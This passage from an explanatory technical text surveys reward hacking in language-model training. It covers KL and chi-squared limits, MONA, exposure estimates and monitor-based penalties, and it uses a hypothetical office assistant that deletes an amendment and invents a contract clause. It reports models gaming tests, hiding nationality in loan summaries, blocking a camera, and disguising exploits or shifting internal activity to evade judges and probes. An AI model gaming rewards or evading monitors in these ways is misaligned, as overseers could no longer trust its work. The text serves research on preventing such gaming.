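To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score rose with the square root of ln M, as predicted, though ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. The theory leaves out rare, very large errors, and the researchers reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The logarithm is therefore more useful for estimating how a limit should grow with data than for choosing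 the limit itself.

### When one action has large consequences

Suppose the office assistant's reference policy makes a certain tool call in 1% of tasks, and training changes only this, so that the assistant makes the call in every task. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, whether the call lists the files in a folder or deletes them. If the trained assistant makes the call in half of all tasks, the divergence is only 1.6 nats. Harmless changes in style can easily produce a larger divergence, since a shift of 0.02 nats per word adds up to 10 nats over a 500-word report.

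The best policy under a KL penalty gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / c). Suppose the reference policy deletes the amendment in 1% of tasks and writes an honest report in the other 99%, and the reward model scores the deletion 2.0 and the honest report 1.5.

| Charge per nat (c) | How often the best policy deletes the amendment |
|---|---|
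| 0.05 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% |

A high penalty coefficient nearly prevents the deletions from spreading, but it would equally hold back a useful new behaviour that started at 1% and raised the score by 0.5. The penalty works much better against actions that the reference policy almost never takes. If deletions started at one task in a million, a coefficient of 0.1 would keep them below one in 5,000.

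The KL penalty can fail altogether if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach arbitrarily high average scores with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises that chance to 1/t. This adds at least 1 to the average score. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats for t = 10, 0.08 for t = 100, and only 0.013 for t = 1,000. If the scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.013 nats could add at most 0.16 to the average.

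Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can work under roughly the same conditions as selection by score. These conditions include errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

Their search for high-scoring text shows why the penalty can look more reliable for chatbots than it would for agents with tools. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.03. A file deletion that the reference policy already makes 1% of the time has a log-probability of −4.6, so the penalty discourages it far less.

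### Measuring changes in outcomes

Small changes in action can also add up to a large change in the world. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from Pan and colleagues' diabetes simulator, in which a policy usually gives slightly less insulin than its reference policy. Each dose is close to the reference dose, but the patient's glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

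They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which charges much more for behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations of that reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain below 0.6 guarantees no improvement.

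If the share of the office assistant's tasks that end without the amendment rises from 1% to 100%, χ² over the folder's final states is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. Applying the KL penalty to states instead of actions would not be enough here, because the KL divergence between the final states is still 4.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues also note that their result applies to a KL penalty on states.

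Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments with hand-written rewards. Three came from Pan and colleagues' study, though in the diabetes simulator the proxy now emphasised the cost of insulin and the true reward was the patient's health. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes, but its proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

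| Environment | Reference policy | Trained without a limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both limits prevented the collapse, but the limit on actions produced almost no improvement over the reference policy in the epidemic and diabetes simulators. These results use the strength of each limit that gave the highest true reward, which a developer would have to estimate.

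Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a chatbot with a learned reward model. Limiting states and limiting actions are equivalent for a single answer, so this test could only compare χ² with KL. The final scores were 16.94 for χ², 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the reference policy. They expect state and action limits to differ for language models that use tools, but they did not test such an agent.

Estimating the χ² divergence takes more work than calculating a KL penalty. The researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its output to adjust the reward. The guarantee also holds only if the reference policy can reach every state the agent reaches. If the reference policy has no file editor, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that uses one. The developers would first need a reference policy that uses the editor acceptably.

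### Staying close to the reward model's training data

The starting policy is only a rough guide to where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the policy close to the answers in the reward model's training data. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in those answers. Training assigns the lowest possible long-run value to any choice that this output marks as unsupported, while supported choices keep their ordinary value.

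The reward model ranked answers more accurately when every word was supported. It agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of these comparisons, but on only 58.1% when answers contained unsupported words. Such answers became more common as ordinary training continued.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, a cap on the reward and two conservative ensembles. Their method reached the highest gold score with reward models of three sizes, and that score kept rising as training continued, while most of the alternatives eventually overoptimised. Their method also remained safe at KL distances where the KL penalty had already failed, which suggests the penalty was ruling out useful answers as well as bad ones.

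The gold model was another language model, and the agents only wrote text. In the office example, the method would block deletions if none appeared in the reward model's training data, but it could block useful file edits for the same reason. The invented clause 14.2 might pass because it uses ordinary legal words in an ordinary order. Even among fully supported answers, the reward model ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

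### Rewarding foresight instead of later outcomes

Some exploits need several steps. Deleting the amendment earns the office assistant nothing by itself, but it makes a later report score higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the deletion with that later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the two methods favour the action that maximises

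ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer sets the approval before seeing the outcome, by judging how much the action will help with the rest of the task. For example, an overseer might give 0.5 for opening both documents and −1 for deleting one. The later report's score would not change either number, so training would not reinforce the deletion. The assistant can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer.

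The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs passed them easily while doing badly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

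In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers swapped nationalities without changing the correct decisions, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference.

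The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two boxes and earn double the reward. Agents that planned one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, did the task properly, but those that planned further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to plan further ahead to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some planning lengths gave good results without agents blocking the camera.

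The benefit depends on not basing the approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result determined the approval. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected decisions again. Asking the overseer to finish the task and rewarding the agent for the result could fail in the same way, because the agent might steer the overseer towards an exploit.

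MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. The programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers, and the office assistant could still invent a clause. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge. The overseer can also be fooled, as can a manager who approves deletions.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. For example, a human expert would probably have given AlphaGo's move 37 little approval. Farquhar and colleagues considered this drawback too serious to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring instead. Their experiments used model judges, programmed tests and simulated records, so they don't show how well MONA works with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

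### Choosing a stopping point

The reward model's score is a poor signal for when to stop training. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the cap held that score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Developers need to save copies of the policy during training and have informed people compare samples of each copy's work with samples from the starting policy. They need to save copies often enough to catch an exploit that spreads as quickly as the one Rahman and colleagues' mathematics model learned.

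Sampling error makes the exact peak hard to find. If people prefer a copy's reports in 60% of 200 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Distinguishing a copy with a true rate of 60% from one at 57% would take about 2,000 comparisons for each. The highest measured rate among several copies also tends to overstate that copy's quality. If ten copies are equally good and each gets 200 comparisons, the highest rate will be about five points too high on average. Developers should therefore test the chosen copy again on new tasks.

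Gao and colleagues' curves can help predict the peak. For best-of-n, the gain divided by d is α − βd, a straight line. Gains of 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2 give α = 1 and β = 0.2, which puts the peak near n = 1,400. If the second gain were 1.3 instead, the predicted peak would be near n = 60,000. Because the prediction is so sensitive to small differences in the gains, developers should use it to decide where to sample next, not to justify further optimisation.

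Stopping early usually sacrifices little quality, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of about 150 answers captures 96% of the gain from choosing the best of 1,400. A sensible rule is to take the earliest copy of the agent whose quality is negligibly below the best, and to stop sooner if people find a serious exploit. Developers should measure the curve again after adding a tool, because the old stopping point came from an agent that didn't have that tool.

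## Checking for gaming before and during training

Stopping early helps only if developers notice gaming in time. Before training, they can estimate which exploit the agent is likely to learn first. During training, they can watch for that exploit and for others that nobody predicted.

### Estimating exposure

Lyu and colleagues turn the two conditions for learning an exploit, that the agent produces it and the reward model accepts it, into a single number:

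exposure = p × a

rewarded answers per step = N × exposure

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, a is the share of those answers that the reward model accepts, and N is the number of answers per training step. Suppose the office assistant writes 256 reports per step and invents a clause in 2% of them, and the reward model accepts 60% of those reports. Then about 3.1 reports per step (0.02 × 0.6 × 256) earn a reward despite containing an invented clause.

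To test this measure, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. A second language model gave the reward by judging whether each answer matched a reference answer. They used seven judges and 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim to be correct. To measure a, they submitted an example of each pattern on 471 problems. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of them, although it judged 98% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly.

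The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to pick up. So the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the percentages rotated across three versions of the policy. They then measured p from 4,000 answers for each version at each level of difficulty.

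The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, each of which lasted 300 steps. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

Six further runs tested the prediction with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one run, 2.1% of answers claimed that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Another 0.6% of answers had an empty explanation, and the judge accepted 90% of those. This gave 3.3 rewarded answers per step for the algorithm claim and 1.4 for the empty explanation. The algorithm claim took over first, at step 60. The researchers had predicted around step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. In all six runs, exposure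 correctly predicted which exploit came first, and that exploit began within its predicted range.

### When exposure is not enough

The policy learned all of these exploits on hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer's reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, compared with about 0.35 for each accepted answer if it accepts seven.

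A pattern can also be rewarded often and still become less common during training. Suppose that on easy questions the office assistant's reward model accepts 70% of ordinary reports but only 60% of reports with an invented clause. The invention does worse than average, so training discourages it. On hard questions, where the reward model might accept only 20% of ordinary reports, training would make the same invention more common if it were still accepted 60% of the time.

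Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. Once one pattern fills most of the answers, another can replace it if the judge accepts the new pattern more often and the policy still produces that pattern occasionally. In one run, "{" took over at step 40, and "Thought process:", which the judge accepted more often, replaced it at step 50.

The experiments used one small policy, patterns that were already known, and fine-tuning to make those patterns common enough to learn. The judges compared mathematical answers with a reference, so they may fail differently from a reward model trained on human preferences.

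The training procedure can also affect how soon gaming becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems, with programmed tests as the reward. Policies that exploited the tests more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half their answers were exploits. Drawing more answers per problem could make policies reach that point sooner, as the formula for rewarded answers per step would suggest. Starting with easy problems also tended to make them reach it sooner, perhaps because the hard problems, where honest success is rare, came later.

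Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would reach the halfway point under eight other procedures. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems, which delayed gaming by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orderings. A developer may therefore be able to postpone gaming by reordering the tasks, although the exploit remains available.

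### Measuring again after adding a tool

A new tool can change both parts of exposure. Suppose the developers give the office assistant a file editor and fine-tune it on examples of how to use the editor. The assistant now invents clauses less often but sometimes deletes an amendment.

| Pattern | Can the assistant edit files? | Share of reports | Share accepted | Rewarded reports per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
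| Invented clause | No | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Invented clause | Yes | 1% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Deleted amendment | Yes | 1.5% | 95% | 3.6 |

The old measurements don't cover deletions, which are now the pattern most open to gaming. The reward model's acceptance rate for an old pattern can also change. If the reward model reads the folder, it may reject most invented clauses while the files are read-only. But an assistant with an editor could write clause 14.2 into the contract before citing it, and the same reward model might then accept the citation.

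Developers should measure p with the prompts, tools and sampling settings that training will use. They can measure a by giving the reward model examples of each exploit, including hand-written ones. A reward model that gives a score rather than a verdict needs a cut-off, such as the average score of honest reports on the same question.

### What a sample can miss

If a developer reads 300 reports and finds no deletions, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. When none are found, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of reports read. With 256 reports per training step, a 1% rate would produce two or three deletions per step on average.

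A larger sample puts a lower ceiling on the rate of a pattern that never appears in it. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a pattern absent from 4,000 answers has a true rate below 0.075%, which allows at most 0.19 rewarded answers per step. No pattern in their main runs took hold with fewer than 1.92 per step.

A sample can still miss very rare patterns. If a pattern occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of missing it, and a run of 300 steps would produce it about eight times. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern collected at least 234 rewards before it took hold, so eight would probably be too few for that to happen. But a run 100 times as long would produce it about 800 times, even if training did not make it more common.

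These calculations assume that the reports are independent and that the developer would recognise the exploit. Three hundred reports on one folder are weak evidence about other folders, and a reader who never checks the file log would count no deletions even if there were many.

### Comparing scores with fresh human judgement

During training, developers should check whether people still agree with the reward model's scores. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people judged summaries to be worse after a policy had over-optimised a learned reward model.

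Developers can compare reward-model scores with human judgements by using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into predicted preferences. In a hypothetical check, raters compare 200 of the office assistant's new reports with reports from its starting policy after every 50 training steps. The raters can see the file log and the copy of the folder saved before each task.

| Training step | Share of new reports the reward model expects people to prefer | Share that informed raters prefer | Gap |
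|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 56% | 1 point |
| 100 | 62% | 61% | 1 point |
| 150 | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| 200 | 75% | 52% | 23 points |

At step 150, the predicted preference has gone up but the raters' preference has not. The raters' figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap justifies pausing to collect a second sample. By step 200, the gap is too large to be due to chance, although raters still slightly prefer the new reports to the original ones.

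Raters who saw only the final reports might also approve of the deletions, which would keep the gap small. An average can also hide a rare exploit, since deletions in 2% of reports could lower the raters' preference by at most two points. Developers should also examine the highest-scoring reports, those that use a new tool, and those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. They should keep these reports separate from the random sample, because including them would distort its estimate of the average.

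### Detecting unusual policies

People can't judge every saved copy of an agent, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect gaming automatically. Their detectors compare an unfamiliar policy with one that people have found acceptable. They measure the distance between the two policies' action probabilities at regular points in an episode, then use either the average or the range of these distances as a warning score.

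The researchers evaluated these scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. If three bad policies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two acceptable ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad policy scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average.

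| Task | Average distance (Jensen-Shannon) | Average distance (Hellinger) | Range of distances (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

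Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on all five. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies. In the epidemic task, six bad policies and seven acceptable ones made 42 pairs, so a single pair changed the AUROC by 2.4 points.

An agent can also behave differently from a trusted policy without behaving badly. The trusted version of the office assistant must already use the file editor well, as must the reference policy in a limit on optimisation. Otherwise, a useful edit will look as unusual as a harmful deletion.

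### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

Developers can also check individual answers during training and act on the results. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares three ways to do this on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for the right format. It could also replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. The model learned this exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After training without any safeguard, 79% of its answers to new problems were exploits.

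One safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward when a monitor flags an answer as an exploit. Screening instead removes flagged answers from the training update. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training to pass the tests by any means or to use loopholes, then leave out that instruction afterwards. They hope the model learns to exploit tests only when told to.

With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept the exploit rate near zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening removed successful exploits but left in correct answers that also replaced the tests, so training kept reinforcing part of the exploit.

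Imperfect monitors gave mixed results over three runs each. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the model learned the exploit in none of the penalty runs and one of the screening runs. When the monitor was a language-model judge, the model learned the exploit in two of the screening runs. Penalties prevented more gaming, but screening harmed coding performance slightly less at the same monitor accuracy.

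A penalty can be too small even when the monitor is usually right. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of exploits and the penalty is 3. A caught exploit earns 0.5 after the penalty and a missed one earns 3.5, so the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so training favours the exploit. If the monitor catches a share r of exploits, the penalty must exceed 3/r for exploits to earn less on average than honest wrong answers. That threshold is 3.33 when r is 0.9 and 6 when r is 0.5. A larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

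Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, and results varied widely between runs. Some models rarely exploited the tests after training, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. It described the loophole, so a developer would have to know about the loophole already to write it.

All these results come from programmed tests and one small model, and the comparison had few runs. A larger follow-up was less encouraging about realistic monitors.

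### Training against a detector

Once a monitor affects the reward, the agent can learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to the same coding loophole with ten runs per condition. With ordinary probe and judge penalties, the agent still learned the exploit in most runs.

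Under a judge penalty, the model learned to make its exploits look legitimate. It followed 29% of them with a written explanation and printed labelled test results in 21%. In runs without a monitor, both figures were 5%.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit, unlike a real monitor's tendency to be fooled by explanations. Among four real monitors with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones generally held up better once the model trained against them.

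The new tricks also fooled judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A separate language model is therefore a weak final check on an agent trained against a similar one.

Probes failed in two stages, as the model first found exploits the probe already missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe missed more. Training the probe on exploits from three earlier runs prevented this when the researchers repeated those runs. On new runs, the probe still suppressed the exploit, but the model's internal activity shifted in a way that evaded it. The successful probe penalty in *Steering RL Training* also used a probe trained on examples of the loophole, which may explain much of the difference between its result and the later failures.

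Screening prevented that internal shift but did not stop the model from using exploits the probe already missed. Stronger penalties suppressed more gaming, but in one setting with a very strong penalty, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced gaming even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned the exploit on the hardest problems, compared with six of ten on the easiest.

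Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In the first, a model answering medical questions could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Redesigned judge and probe monitors reduced this behaviour to the level seen in training without the loophole. In the second, a model writing biographies could earn reward by inventing facts. A stronger and more sensitive judge stopped this, but the redesigned probe barely helped.

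### Using internal activity to adjust the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a general sign of shortcuts in a model's internal activity. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations. One sentence in each pair described a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem, and the other described doing the task properly. For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the model's internal activity on each sentence and averaged the differences between the two. The resulting direction, a pattern of activity associated with taking a shortcut, correctly ordered the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

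They then trained language models on programming problems with permission to rewrite the tests. Exploits scored higher than other answers along the shortcut direction, with an AUROC of 97.0%. Control directions for traits such as wordiness and formality had AUROCs of only 51% to 57%.

During training, Wu and Tang reduced the reward of answers with above-average shortcut scores. For Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the exploit rate after training fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, compared with 31.6% when a judge applied a penalty. The share of programming problems solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, close to the 15.2% reached when the model trained without access to the tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the exploit rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%.

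The method still left many exploits, and the models were small. The shortcut direction stayed almost the same after ordinary training, but it may not survive long training against a penalty based on it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing permission to edit the tests is generally simpler. The method may be more useful when honest work requires editing them.

### After finding an exploit

If the raters find that the office assistant has learned to delete amendments, the developers should stop the run and save examples of the behaviour before changing anything. They can then make the folder read-only, or give the reward model the saved copy of the folder and new human labels.

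They should then retrain from a copy of the assistant saved before the exploit spread, so that training has far less bad behaviour to undo. Suppose the repair reduces the reward model's acceptance of deletions from 95% to 30%. A copy that deletes an amendment in 1.5% of tasks would then earn about 1.2 rewards per step for deletions, while a copy that has learned to do it in 40% of tasks would earn about 31.

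After one exploit is blocked, another can replace it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and all four still led to exploitation. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally come first, and a different one took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the remaining two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the same exploit still came first. The policy had produced the blocked pattern too rarely for it to have been the main danger.

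After the repair, the office assistant's most exposed pattern is the invented clause, at 1.5 rewards per step compared with 1.2 for deletions. Before restarting, the developers need to measure every known pattern again and check that the repaired reward model still gives high scores to honest reports that use the file editor. They should also keep some examples of each exploit out of the repair data so they can test, for example, whether the reward model recognises deletions in general or only the ones it has seen.
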